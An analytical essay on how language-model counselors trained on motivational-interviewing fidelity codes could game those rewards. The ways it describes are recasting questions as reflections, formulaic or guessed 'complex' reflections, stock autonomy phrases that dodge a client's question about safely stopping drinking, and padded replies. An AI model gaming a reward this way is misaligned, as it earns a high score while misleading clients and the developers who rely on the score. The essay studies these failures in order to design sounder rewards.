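# Goodhart Effects When Dialogue Models Are Trained on Counseling Process Codes

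## Motivational interviewing, its fidelity codes, and how a code becomes a reward

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counseling style that helps people resolve mixed feelings about change by drawing out their own reasons for it. Researchers check whether a session was really MI by using process codes, which label and rate what the counselor does rather than what happens to the client afterwards. Developers of language-model counselors now use these codes to grade their models and, in part, to train them. Training on a code may improve a model's counseling, but it may also improve only its score. Economists and AI researchers call the resulting gap between score and purpose a Goodhart effect.

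Suppose a client says, "I know I should cut down, but a few beers are the only thing that switches my head off after work." If the counselor asks, "How many do you have on a usual night?", a coder marks a Question. "Beer helps you unwind" repeats the client's meaning and adds little, so the coder marks a Simple Reflection. "You'd like to drink less, and you haven't found another way to get some peace in the evening" is a Complex Reflection because it adds something the client implied but didn't say. "You're drinking like an alcoholic and making excuses for it" labels and criticizes the client, so it is a Confront. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2014) defines all four codes, none of which depends on how much the client drinks afterward.

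### Motivational interviewing and its spirit

William Miller first described MI in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, Miller and Rollnick (2009) describe ambivalent people, like the drinker in the example, as stuck between arguments for and against change that cancel each other out. When a counselor argues for cutting down, the client tends to argue against it. The MI counselor therefore listens for change talk, the client's own speech in favor of change ("I should cut down"), and responds to it more than to sustain talk, the speech in favor of staying the same ("the only thing that switches my head off"). MI took reflective listening from Carl Rogers's client-centered counseling, but Rogers rejected the idea of reinforcing some kinds of client speech over others.

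Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, propose that MI works through a technical component and a relational one. Gates, Phythian and Britt (2026), in *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of MI for veterinary practice, describe the technical account as a chain in which the counselor's MI-consistent behavior evokes change talk, change talk strengthens the client's commitment language, and commitment language predicts what the client later does. In the relational account, an empathic style that respects the client's autonomy makes the client more open to change, regardless of the particular sentences the counselor uses.

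The relational account relies on what MI trainers call the spirit of MI, the attitude that a counselor's techniques should express. Its usual elements are partnership, acceptance, compassion and evocation. Gates and colleagues list empowerment instead of evocation, but the idea is much the same, that motivation has to come from within the client. They warn that without this attitude, the skills can turn into persuasion or manipulation. Miller and Rollnick first described the spirit because they had seen counselors practice MI by formula, which they compare to the words of a song without its music.

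Miller and Rollnick describe a trial in which MI had almost no effect on drug use. The therapists followed a highly structured manual. Because each client had only one session, the manual required a change plan by the end of it, whether or not the client was ready. Paul Amrhein and co-workers later analyzed the clients' speech. In about two thirds of the clients, commitment to change grew over the session, and as a group these clients abstained almost completely during the following year. In the remaining third, commitment fell back to zero when planning began, and these clients kept using drugs, though half as often as before. The analysis is retrospective, and clients who were not ready for a plan might have done worse with any counselor. Still, in Miller and Rollnick's view, a skilled counselor would have dropped the planning at that point, whereas these therapists continued and would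 have received full marks on a checklist that counted completed change plans.

### What the MITI measures

Fidelity is how closely a session follows the treatment the counselor set out to deliver. The most common instrument for measuring it in MI is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), now in version 4.2.1. A coder listens to a random 20-minute segment of a session and scores it, knowing beforehand which change the conversation is about.

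One of the coder's tasks is to give four global ratings from 1 to 5, starting from a default of 3. Each rating is a single judgment of the whole segment.

- **Cultivating Change Talk** rates how actively the counselor encourages the client's speech in favor of change.
- **Softening Sustain Talk** rates how well the counselor avoids lingering on the reasons against it.
- **Partnership** rates how far the counselor shares power and treats the client as the main expert on the client's own change.
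- **Empathy** rates how well the counselor grasps the client's point of view and conveys that grasp. At the top of the scale this includes things the client means but has not said. Warmth and sympathy do not count toward it.

The coder's other job is to tally behaviors without judging their quality. The ten codes are Giving Information, Persuade, Persuade with Permission, Question, Simple Reflection, Complex Reflection, Affirm, Seeking Collaboration, Emphasizing Autonomy and Confront. The coder splits the counselor's speech into complete thoughts and gives each at most one code. Each code can count only once within an uninterrupted stretch of counselor speech. A coder who cannot decide between a simple and a complex reflection marks a simple one.

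The ratings and tallies feed a handful of summary scores, four of which have thresholds.

| Summary score | Calculation | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | (Partnership + Empathy) / 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical | (Cultivating Change Talk + Softening Sustain Talk) / 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Percent complex reflections (%CR) | complex reflections / all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio (R:Q) | all reflections / questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |

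A counselor who asks 15 questions and offers 30 reflections, 15 of them complex, reaches "good" on the last two lines. The totals for MI-adherent behavior (Seeking Collaboration, Affirm, and Emphasizing Autonomy) and non-adherent behavior (Confront and Persuade) have no threshold.

Moyers and colleagues wrote the MITI to check treatment in clinical trials, give clinicians feedback, and inform hiring and training. They suggest thresholds for judging a clinician's basic competence and proficiency, but caution that these are based on expert opinion, lack normative or other validity data, and should be used alongside other evidence. This is not quite consistent with an appendix to the manual, where they state that there is enough empirical evidence to keep the thresholds for complex reflections and R:Q, but cite no study at that point. Gates and colleagues agree with the more cautious passage,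 attributing the thresholds to expert consensus.

The current version of the MITI, version 4, also has no score for MI spirit. The previous version averaged ratings of evocation, collaboration and support for autonomy into a spirit score. Version 4 replaced these with Partnership and the two ratings of how the counselor handles client language. The new ratings cover parts of MI spirit, but compassion, for instance, has no rating of its own. A single score computed from the MITI therefore leaves out something that the founders of MI consider essential.

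The MITI is derived from the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), a larger scheme that codes both the counselor's and the client's speech. Houck, Moyers and colleagues updated the MISC in *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*. *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* notes that the MISC has more than 30 variables and takes a great deal of labor. The shorter MITI does not code the client's speech, so a MITI coder rates the counselor's efforts to evoke change talk but does not count the change talk that follows.

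### From a code to a reward

Human coders are too slow to supervise the training of a language model. Jelsma, Mertens and colleagues (2015), in *How to Measure Motivational Interviewing Fidelity in Randomized Controlled Trials*, report that training one MITI coder takes more than 40 hours, and a model's training run can need scores for many thousands of replies. Developers instead use a classifier trained on sessions that humans have coded, or a language model with the coding rules in its instructions. Lyssn, a company that sells software for scoring clinicians' sessions with AI, already reports the full set of MITI 4.2.1 ratings, counts and summary scores, though its guide sets the "fair" threshold for the technical score at 3.5, while the manual sets it at 3.

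An automated coder makes errors, and if it reads only text, it also lacks the intonation that human coders rely on. Jelsma and colleagues advise against coding from transcripts alone because intonation can distinguish a reflection from a question, or a Persuade from a Confront. A text chatbot has no intonation, so the scorer can use only the wording, all of which the model in training controls.

The developer next converts codes into a number. A simple rule might add a point for each complex reflection and subtract one for each confrontation. A broader rule might average the four global ratings or use R:Q. The simple rule can score a single reply, while global ratings and R:Q apply only to a longer stretch of conversation. Some developers skip the codes, though the alternatives have their own weaknesses. They may train a reward model, whose output score serves as the training signal, on clinicians'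 choices between pairs of replies, or they may take the score from a simulated client played by another language model.

Reinforcement learning then changes the model so that rewarded replies become more likely. The model in training is the policy. In one common method, group relative policy optimization, the policy writes several replies to the same client message, the scorer gives each a reward, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each reply:

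Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of reply i, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the four answers to the drinker form the group, with made-up rewards of 1 for the complex reflection, 0.5 for the simple one, 0 for the question and −1 for the confrontation, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.74. The advantages are then about 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. Both reflections become more likely and the confrontation much less likely, as most MI trainers would want. The question also becomes a little less likely because its reward is below the group average. The calculation does not include the reason for asking it, though a counselor may need to know how much this client drinks, for example to judge whether stopping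 suddenly is safe.

Dividing by s also amplifies small differences in score. If three replies score 0.90 and one scores 0.92, the best one has an advantage of about 1.73, exactly as it would if the three scored 0 and the best scored 1. As the policy improves and its replies become more alike, the algorithm keeps amplifying the small differences that remain. Late in training, those differences may be due more to quirks of the scorer than to the quality of the counseling.

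A developer might accept a signal like this because client outcomes, though they are the point of counseling, are hard to use as rewards. The drug trial that Miller and Rollnick discuss followed clients for a year, whereas a policy needs its rewards within minutes or hours. Outcomes are also noisy, since a client's drinking depends on work, family and chance as well as on the session, and it is hard to tell from one outcome at the end of a year which of a hundred replies contributed to it. Satisfaction ratings are available immediately, but they encourage flattery. The drinker might well give five stars to a model that agreed he had earned his beers, while a MITI coder would give the same agreement a lower score for Softening Sustain Talk.

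Process codes seem to avoid these problems. They apply to each session as it happens, come with written rules, and carry professional authority. *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills*, a randomized trial of training methods for US veterans' and military clinicians, used the MITI as its primary outcome. The technical account of MI also gives a reason to expect good codes to lead to good results. But on that account, the counselor's behavior changes drinking through the client's speech and then the client's commitment. A reward for reflections covers only the first of these steps, and how reliably the others follow is an empirical question, even for human counselors.

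### Proxy, target and four forms of Goodhart effect

The score is a proxy, which the developer measures and rewards in place of the target, the benefit to the client that the developer wants. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing the proxy weakens its link to the target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. The corresponding behavior in a trained model is reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without improving the target, or while making it worse.

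Whether optimizing a proxy merely stops helping or does harm depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a proxy that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. The Goodhart effect is weak when the discrepancy is normally distributed. When the discrepancy has much heavier tails than the goal, so that huge errors are rare but do occur, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal among the very highest scores. In counseling, the heavy-tailed case corresponds to a scorer that is nearly right on ordinary replies but greatly overrates a few odd ones. A policy optimized hard enough against that scorer ends up producing the odd replies.

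Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. They often occur together, but they call for different repairs.

In **regressional** Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise, because any imperfect proxy reflects both the goal and noise. Suppose a classifier scores candidate replies, and its errors and the replies' real quality are normally distributed with equal variance. A reply that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable, but it is fairly mild because the chosen reply is still better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount the score accordingly. More accurate coding also reduces the effect.

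In **extremal** Goodhart, optimization pushes behavior outside the range in which the link between a code and client outcomes was observed. Suppose the ratio of reflections to questions (R:Q) runs from about 0.5 to 3 in a set of human sessions, and clients do better toward the upper end. A policy rewarded for every extra reflection may reach 20 reflections per question. The human sessions provide no evidence of how clients respond to that ratio, and a client who hears every sentence reflected back may leave. The thresholds in the MITI manual can't be used to detect the problem, because they set a minimum for "good" but no maximum. A developer can guard against this by capping the reward or by keeping the policy close to the way human counselors talk.

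A **causal** Goodhart effect can occur when a proxy and a goal move together but the proxy does not produce the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favor length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. In counseling, the common cause could be the client's readiness to change. Clients who are close to a decision say more about their reasons, which gives the counselor richer material for complex reflections, and they are also more likely to change. Sessions with a high %CR would then precede good outcomes even if the reflections did nothing. A policy that learned to produce complex reflections for every client would raise %CR without changing the clients' readiness. More accurate coding would not solve this problem, because the codes are already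 correct. Detecting it requires an experiment that changes the counselor's behavior and then follows the clients.

In the **adversarial** form, someone with different goals responds to the measure. Human counselors can do this by choosing which recordings to hand in, and Jelsma and colleagues recommend recording every session partly to prevent such selection. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases created by the incentive itself, in which an agent rewarded on a metric finds some other way to move it, as when people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. If a classifier marks nearly anything beginning with "It sounds like" as a reflection, a policy might learn to begin every reply that way. This requires no plan to deceive, because the update rule favors whatever scores above the group. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a narrower definition,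 under which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Its experiments used models too weak for that, and it warns that its results may not hold for stronger ones. A developer who notices the stock opening can retrain the classifier to ignore it, but the policy will still be rewarded for any other phrase the classifier mislabels.

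## What the scoring rules allow: high scores without the skill

Even if the classifier never makes a mistake, a policy can raise its fidelity score without much skill, because the MITI's counting rules give credit to some replies that take little skill and may not help the client. If we assume that the reward is the MITI score and that a coder assigns it exactly as the manual directs, we can identify these replies from the rules alone, but only training experiments can show whether a model would find them.

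### How a coder counts one reply

Moyers and colleagues call an uninterrupted stretch of counselor speech a volley, which in a text chat is roughly one reply. Each code counts only once per volley, so four questions in the same reply count as one. Three reflections in the same reply also count as one, and the coder marks a single Complex Reflection if any of them is complex.

These limits stop a counselor from raising the reflection count by stringing reflections together in one reply, but R:Q can still be manipulated. Only the first reflection and the first question in a reply count, so a counselor can raise R:Q by spreading reflections over many replies and grouping questions into a few.

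Suppose a counselor asks 12 questions and offers 15 reflections, 7 of them complex, with each question and reflection in a separate reply. R:Q is 15/12, or 1.25, and %CR is 7/15, or 47%, so both scores fall between "fair" and "good". If the counselor asks the same 12 questions in three batches of four, the coder counts only 3 questions and R:Q rises to 5, even though the counselor has listened no better and the client has had to answer four questions at a time.

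Spreading out reflections can be just as mechanical. A client's "yeah" normally doesn't end a volley, but it can if it answers a reflection. A counselor who makes one small reflection, waits for a "yeah" and makes another may earn a code each time.

### Turning questions into reflections

The counselor can also raise R:Q by rephrasing questions as statements. "What would make quitting worth it for you?" is a Question, whereas "You're wondering what would make quitting worth it" has the form of a reflection. Recasting 6 of the 12 questions this way leaves the session with 6 questions and 21 reflections, which raises R:Q from 1.25 to 3.5. This is R:Q inflation, a rise in the ratio that comes from avoiding or disguising questions rather than from listening more.

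In one of the manual's examples, a client's mother insists on her independence but phones four times a day. The manual classifies "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants" as a Complex Reflection, but the same sentence becomes a Question if it starts with "Are you" instead of "You're".

In speech, tone can make a coder count a reflection as a question. In *A feasibility trial of parent HPV vaccine reminders and phone-based motivational interviewing* (Staras, Richardson and colleagues, 2021), a psychologist who trains others in MI phoned parents about the vaccine for their children. Her reflection-to-question ratio (R:Q) over seven calls was only 0.68. On review, the team found that her intonation had "spoiled" a number of reflections, which the coder had marked as closed questions. In a text chat, a question mark signals a question as intonation does in speech,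 and a policy can leave it out so that the sentence reads as a reflection.

Some recast questions would not be coded as reflections. A reflection has to convey back something the client has said, and coders give no credit for a statement that only sets up a question. If the client never touched on what might make quitting worthwhile, a careful coder could refuse to code a statement about it as a reflection. The total of 21 also assumes that none of the six questions shared a reply with a reflection. If all six did, those replies already had the one reflection code each is allowed, so the total stays at 15 and R:Q is 15/6, or 2.5, which is still above the "good" threshold of 2:1.

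The effect on %CR depends on how the coder labels the recast lines. If all six of the added reflections count as complex, %CR rises to 13/21, or 62%. If all six count as simple, it falls to 7/21, or 33%, which is below the threshold for "fair". Training a policy on both scores therefore rewards recasting each question as a claim about the client that goes beyond what the client said.

Rewording a question as a statement may help the client, because it may feel less like an interrogation. But the counselor understands no more than before, and if the statement is wrong, the client has to correct it. Some questions also have no good substitute. For example, saying "You have a fair few most nights" won't tell the counselor how much the client drinks.

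Other questions don't count in the ratio because coders give them a different code. "How can I help you with this?" counts as Seeking Collaboration. In another of the manual's examples, the counselor tells clients that they know themselves best and then asks what should go into the treatment plan. The coder marks the whole passage as Emphasizing Autonomy and records no Question.

The ratio has no upper limit. If q of the session's 27 replies contain a question and the rest contain a reflection, then

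R:Q = (27 − q) / q

The fewer questions remain, the more a policy gains by dropping another. Going from 12 questions to 11 raises the ratio by about 0.2, while going from two to one raises it by 13.5. At zero questions the ratio is undefined. Adding 1 to the denominator would fix that, but dropping the last question would then raise the score from 13.5 to 27, even if that question was about safety.

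In sessions with human counselors, a high ratio of reflections to questions (R:Q) can come from asking few questions. *Treatment Fidelity of a Nurse-Led Motivational Interviewing-Based Pre-Treatment in Pain Rehabilitation* (Mertens, Forsberg and colleagues, 2015) used an earlier version of the MITI to score 64 sessions from a Dutch trial. Two nurses delivered MI, and two others delivered pain education that was not meant to be MI. R:Q averaged 3.53 in the education sessions and 1.01 in the MI sessions. The MI nurses made twice as many reflections, about 22 a session against 11, but they asked three times as many questions, about 25 against 8.

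One of the education nurses accounted for that group's high average. Dividing the group's mean number of reflections by its mean number of questions gives only about 1.4, so a few sessions with hardly any questions probably pulled the average up. The difference in R:Q between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that education generally scores higher than MI. Still, sessions that were not MI passed the threshold, and a developer who averaged R:Q over training conversations would have the same problem.

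The ratio also doesn't depend on how much a counselor reflects. In *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention*, advisers averaged an R:Q of 1.8 with only about five questions and six reflections per session. Just 9% of their reflections were complex, and their average rating for MI spirit was below the threshold for beginners.

### Formulaic reflections

A formulaic reflection has the form of a reflection but requires little or no listening. The counselor may use a stock opener, repeat the client's words, or add a guessed feeling so that the reflection counts as complex.

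A counselor who merely parrots clients might tell the drinker from the earlier example, "It sounds like a few beers are the only thing that switches your head off." The coder marks this as a Simple Reflection, although it shows only that the counselor can repeat a sentence. The reply also repeats the wrong part of what he said, his reason for drinking, and leaves out his remark that he should cut down.

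A reflection counts the same whether the counselor reflects the client's reluctance to change or his willingness. One client in the manual isn't ready to check his blood sugar every day but could do it once a week. The reply "It's really hard to get that test in every day" is coded as a Complex Reflection, even though, according to the manual, it should lower the rating for Softening Sustain Talk. Adding a point for each complex reflection would therefore reward the counselor for dwelling on the obstacle.

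Guessing is a quicker way to earn the complex label. "It sounds like you're ashamed of how much you need them" adds meaning to what the drinker said, and a coder could well mark it as complex, even though the drinker said nothing about shame. If the guess is wrong, he has to correct the counselor, and if he is unsure of his own feelings, he may accept the counselor's version of them. The MITI penalizes such errors mainly through the Empathy rating, which drops to 2 when reflections often misinterpret the client. For the behavior counts, coders should rely on inference as little as possible, so a plausible but wrong guess may score the same as an accurate reflection.

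In the worked session, changing one reflection is enough to move %CR from 47% (7/15) into the "good" range. The counselor can make one simple reflection complex, which raises %CR to 53% (8/15), or leave one simple reflection out, which raises it to 50% (7/14).

### Stock phrases

Some sentences receive an MI-consistent code almost regardless of what the client has said. "It's entirely up to you" counts as Emphasizing Autonomy, and "Would it be all right if I shared something?" counts as Seeking Collaboration. In the stock-phrase pattern, a model uses such sentences where they don't fit the client's situation.

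Suppose the drinker later says, "My hands shake until I've had a drink. Is it safe to just stop?" A counselor who replies, "That's entirely up to you, and nobody can make that choice for you," earns the autonomy code without answering the client's factual question, even though stopping suddenly after heavy drinking can be dangerous. A neutral answer would count as Giving Information, which doesn't enter any of the summary scores. A firm warning could score worse, because the manual codes "Continuing to drink at these levels can really harm your liver" as Persuade, a non-adherent behavior. A reward calculated as adherent minus non-adherent behaviors would add a point for the evasive reply and could subtract one for the warning.

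Stock phrases can also change the code of the sentence next to them. When a counselor tells a client that cardiac rehab is the best choice for them, the coder marks Persuade. When a counselor says "The choice is yours" and then recommends staying in treatment, the coder marks Emphasizing Autonomy and Persuade with Permission. Both clients hear advice, but under the same reward the first counselor loses a point and the second gains one. One request for general permission can also cover several minutes of advice.

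Moyers and colleagues anticipated some of this. An affirmation has to be specific and genuine, so "Way to go!" doesn't count. Coders typically stop counting affirmations after the first two or three, which the manual calls the three strikes rule. They can withhold the Seeking Collaboration code from a rote "What do you think of that?" They should also mark Emphasizing Autonomy only when reasonably confident, because the developers consider it harder to achieve than an affirmation. But the three strikes rule has no equivalent for autonomy statements, and a coder who reads text can't hear whether a counselor is being genuine.

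### Verbosity

A counselor can also earn more codes by making each reply longer. Each kind of code counts only once per volley, so ten reflections earn no more than one. But a volley can receive up to eight different codes, so the rule still rewards a reply that contains one of each kind.

A long reply to the drinker might be: "Beer gives you some peace after a day that takes everything out of you. It took honesty to tell me that. What you do about it is completely your choice. Would it be all right if I shared some other ways to unwind?" A coder could mark the four sentences, in order, as Complex Reflection, Affirm, Emphasizing Autonomy and Seeking Collaboration. The last doesn't also count as a Question. A shorter reply, "You'd like to drink less, and you need some peace in the evening," earns only the reflection code, though it states both sides of his dilemma and leaves him to respond.

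Over 27 replies, a counselor could receive 27 codes for autonomy, 27 for collaboration and about 3 for affirmation, a total of 57 MI-adherent behaviors. The counselors in *Motivational interviewing for weight management among college students during COVID-19* averaged about 15. A human coder would probably reject many of the 57 as rote, but a developer who scores each reply separately would miss the repetition.

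Longer replies also raise %CR, because one complex reflection is enough for the whole volley to be coded as complex. Suppose each reflective sentence has a 30% chance of counting as complex, independently of the others. A reply with one such sentence then has a 30% chance of being coded as complex, and a reply with four has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, chance. The counselor's score goes from below "fair" to well above "good" without any more insight per sentence.

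Long replies give the client several things to answer at once and less room to talk, which is a serious loss on the technical account of MI. In a spoken session, longer volleys mean fewer of them in 20 minutes, which limits the damage to the score. A chat evaluation with a fixed number of turns removes that limit. The MITI doesn't measure talk time, but coders using an older version of the MISC go through the recording separately to measure how long each person talks. CASAA, a center at the University of New Mexico, developed both instruments.

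The developer's software may reward verbosity even more. If it counts reflections sentence by sentence and adds them up, it drops the limit of one per volley, and a reply with five reflections scores five points.

### Thresholds, caps and target bands

A counselor with an R:Q of 2:1 has reached the "good" threshold and gains nothing on this score by going to 3:1. If a developer uses R:Q itself as the reward, the reward keeps rising past that threshold, so a model earns more at 3:1 than at 2:1, and even more at 26:1.

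People who report MITI scores often treat higher scores as always better. *Short-Term Efficacy of a Multi-Modal Intervention Program to Improve Custom-Made Footwear Use* states in the notes to a results table that behavior counts have no pre-defined maximum and that higher scores indicate better adherence to MI. Lyssn's *MITI Metrics Guide* gives "fair" and "good" benchmarks for R:Q without an upper limit. This convention does little harm when a supervisor reads the score alongside a recording, but a training algorithm uses only the score and will raise it as far as it can.

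A developer could instead use one of three bounded rewards. A pass-fail reward gives 1 for an R:Q of at least 2 and 0 otherwise. A capped reward rises in proportion to R:Q until the ratio reaches 2, then stays at 1. A target band gives 1 for any ratio from 1 to 3. Outside the band, the reward here equals R:Q for ratios below 1 and 3 divided by R:Q for ratios above 3. The upper limit of 3 is illustrative.

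| Questions | Reflections | R:Q (no limit) | Pass-fail | Capped at 2 | Band from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (original session) | 15 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 9 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 (six questions recast) | 21 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |

A pass-fail reward removes the reason to recast more than three questions, but it gives a weak training signal. If every conversation in a group passes, or every one fails, all rewards equal the group's average and the policy learns nothing from them. The capped reward gives some guidance below the threshold, but it still rewards recasting the first three questions, and the session with a single question still gets full marks. Another part of the reward, such as a point for every reflection, may also push a policy toward single-question sessions, even though this score gives it no reason to go that far.

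Only the band gives the original session full marks and penalizes the extreme one. But the developer has to choose its upper limit, and the manual gives no maximum. A band that is too narrow would penalize a skilled counselor who has good reason to ask very little. If it is too wide, most of the recasting would go unpenalized, and even the band used here lets the counselor recast five of the six questions without losing marks.

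A policy can also satisfy the band, which prevents extreme ratios, without asking anything useful. When a counselor adds "Is that right?" to a reflection, the coder marks both a reflection and a question. Suppose a policy reflects in all 27 replies and adds this tag to nine of them. Its R:Q is 27/9, or 3, so it receives the full reward even though it never asks a real question.

Limiting one score also shifts the training pressure to the others. Once every conversation in a group has the same R:Q reward, differences in %CR or MI-adherent behaviors determine which replies become more likely. A developer who limits only the ratio may therefore get a model that guesses at feelings more often or makes more statements about autonomy. Limiting every score would reduce this, and the three strikes rule already limits affirmations. But once a model reaches all the limits, the codes give it no further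 guidance on how to counsel well.

### Whether the global ratings close the gap

The MITI combines behavior counts with global ratings, which Moyers and colleagues intended to cover what counting misses. The rater hears a whole segment, including the client's side, and can notice that the twentieth "It's up to you" means less than the first. The manual tells raters to consider a lower Partnership score when the counselor asks permission for almost every comment, asks in a perfunctory tone, or doesn't wait for an answer. A counselor who uses good technique to keep the client talking about reasons not to change should score low on Softening Sustain Talk.

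The Dutch pain sessions suggest that such ratings can reveal weaknesses that the ratio misses. Mertens and colleagues report that MI spirit averaged 2.01 in the education sessions, which had an R:Q of 3.53, and 3.41 in the MI sessions. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined two raters' scores, but not in the first rater's scores alone. Ratings can also be high when the ratio is low. The student weight-management counselors averaged over 4.3 on both the relational and the technical score, but their R:Q of 0.93 was below "fair". *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils* describes the counts as affecting the global scores without correlating directly with them. Because the two measures can differ, a developer could give credit for the counts only when Partnership and Empathy are high.

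This protection is weaker if the rater works from text, because some descriptions of a high rating mention the same kinds of sentences that the codes count. At the top of the Empathy scale, the counselor "uses many accurate complex reflections", and at the top of the Partnership scale, the counselor explicitly identifies the client as the expert and decision maker. A policy can produce "You're the expert on your own life" in any conversation. To tell whether the sentence is more than a formula, the rater has to compare it with what the client said and what the counselor did next.

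Not every automated rater can make that comparison. In *Rate My Therapist*, Xiao, Imel and colleagues (2015) trained a model on the counselor's words to predict human empathy ratings for 200 MI sessions. Using human transcripts, its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.71. Phrases typical of high-empathy sessions included "it sounds like", "what I'm hearing" and "so you feel", while those typical of low-empathy sessions included "have you ever" and "you need to". Xiao and colleagues note that these phrases illustrate the difference in language and are not the direct cues behind the predictions. But because the model did not use the client's words, it could not check whether a reflection was accurate. Human counselors who often say "it sounds like" may well be better listeners, but a policy could learn the phrase alone. A modern language model can read both sides of the conversation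 but might still give the phrasing too much weight.

A policy could exploit the scoring rules even when a careful human applies them. A counselor can score high on Softening Sustain Talk when the client offers no sustain talk at all, because the rater is not supposed to guess why it is missing. Moyers and colleagues accept that this will produce some "dubiously high ratings". A policy could get one by steering the client away from doubts that the client needed to discuss. The manual also warns that the MITI is of limited value when a counselor deliberately stays neutral about a client's decision, and that scores may be low even though neutrality was appropriate. Rewarding the technical score in such conversations would train the policy to take a side.

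Researchers sometimes drop the global ratings because raters disagree on them. In *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, agreement on the five global ratings was so low that the researchers left them out and judged delivery from the behavior counts. On scales where 1 means perfect agreement, Mertens and colleagues' two raters reached 0.94 for R:Q but only 0.62 for MI spirit and 0.17 for support of the client's autonomy. A developer who kept only the most reliable score would have kept R:Q, the ratio that the education sessions passed. But Jelsma and colleagues found that agreement on R:Q ranged from poor to fair in several studies.

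Short conversations are also hard to rate as a whole. For sessions of two to five minutes, the manual suggests that it may be best to code only the behavior counts. A developer who rewards single replies or brief exchanges has much the same problem, and would need longer conversations to get meaningful global ratings. Before training on those ratings, the developer could also test the rater on pairs of transcripts that differ only in the client's words, changed so that the counselor's reflections no longer fit. If the Empathy rating stays the same, the rater is scoring the counselor's phrasing rather than how well the counselor understands the client.

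## Studies of whether fidelity codes predict client change

How easily a policy can raise its score without helping clients depends partly on how closely the codes track client benefit before training. If the link is weak, most ways to raise the score do nothing for the client. Researchers have measured this link many times in recordings of human counselors. Nobody rewarded counselors or models for the codes in these studies, so the results describe the proxy before optimization.

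### From counselor to client to behavior

In Miller and Rose's technical account, skilled counseling should lead clients to produce more change talk and less sustain talk, which should then lead to behavior change. Researchers usually test these two steps separately, correlating what the counselor does with what the client says in the same session, and then the client's speech with drinking or other behavior months later. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the proportion of variation that two measures share. At r = 0.3, they share 9%.

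The largest test is *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018), which pooled 36 studies of 3,025 people, most of them drinkers or drug users who had not sought treatment. The team, which included Theresa Moyers, the lead author of the MITI, asked the original researchers for raw correlations and got them for 34 of the 36 samples. This reduces the risk that unpublished null results bias the averages. The paper extends *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014), which analyzed 12 studies of 1,004 people. The table gives the pooled correlations from both papers, with signs set so that a positive number always means more of what the row describes.

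| Link | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent behavior and more change talk | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| MI-consistent behavior and more sustain talk | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.40 |
| MI-inconsistent behavior and more sustain talk | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Share of MI-consistent behavior and share of change talk | – | 0.11 |
| %CR and share of change talk | – | 0.05 |
| R:Q and share of change talk | – | 0.03 (n.s.) |
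| Change talk and better outcome | 0.06 (n.s.) | about 0 (n.s.) |
| Sustain talk and worse outcome | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Balance of change talk over sustain talk and better outcome | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Empathy and better outcome | – | 0.04 (n.s.) |
| MI spirit and better outcome | – | 0.04 (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically significant; a dash means the analysis did not include the link.)

The highest correlation, 0.55, is weaker support for rewarding MI-consistent behavior than its size suggests, because the same behavior also goes with more sustain talk, where the theory predicts less. Session length explains part of both correlations, since sessions ran from 15 minutes to two hours and longer ones contain more of every coded behavior. Magill and colleagues don't think length explains all of it. MI invites clients to explore both sides of their ambivalence, so good technique should bring out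 both kinds of talk. Using shares instead of counts largely removes the effect of length, and the 0.55 correlation then falls to 0.11.

The content of a counselor's reflections also matters, but the counts ignore it. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analyzed the sequence of statements in 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. Reflections about taking medication usually drew change talk, while reflections about not taking it drew sustain talk. After a question about not taking it, 58% of the patients' statements were sustain talk and 8% were change talk. Neutral talk followed the counselor's affirmations and statements about the patient's control nine times out of ten, though the researchers had expected more change talk.

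The order of statements within sessions gives the technical account some support. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, a narrative review, describes 97 emergency department sessions in which change talk was significantly more likely after MI-consistent counselor behavior, but not after any other kind of counselor behavior. Studies of this type avoid the problem of session length. According to Magill and colleagues, they find that MI-consistent behavior raises the odds of change talk more than the odds of sustain talk. In *Dairy veterinarians' skills in motivational interviewing are linked to client verbal behavior*, more skilled vets also heard more change talk, but the results for sustain talk and for the balance between the two were inconclusive.

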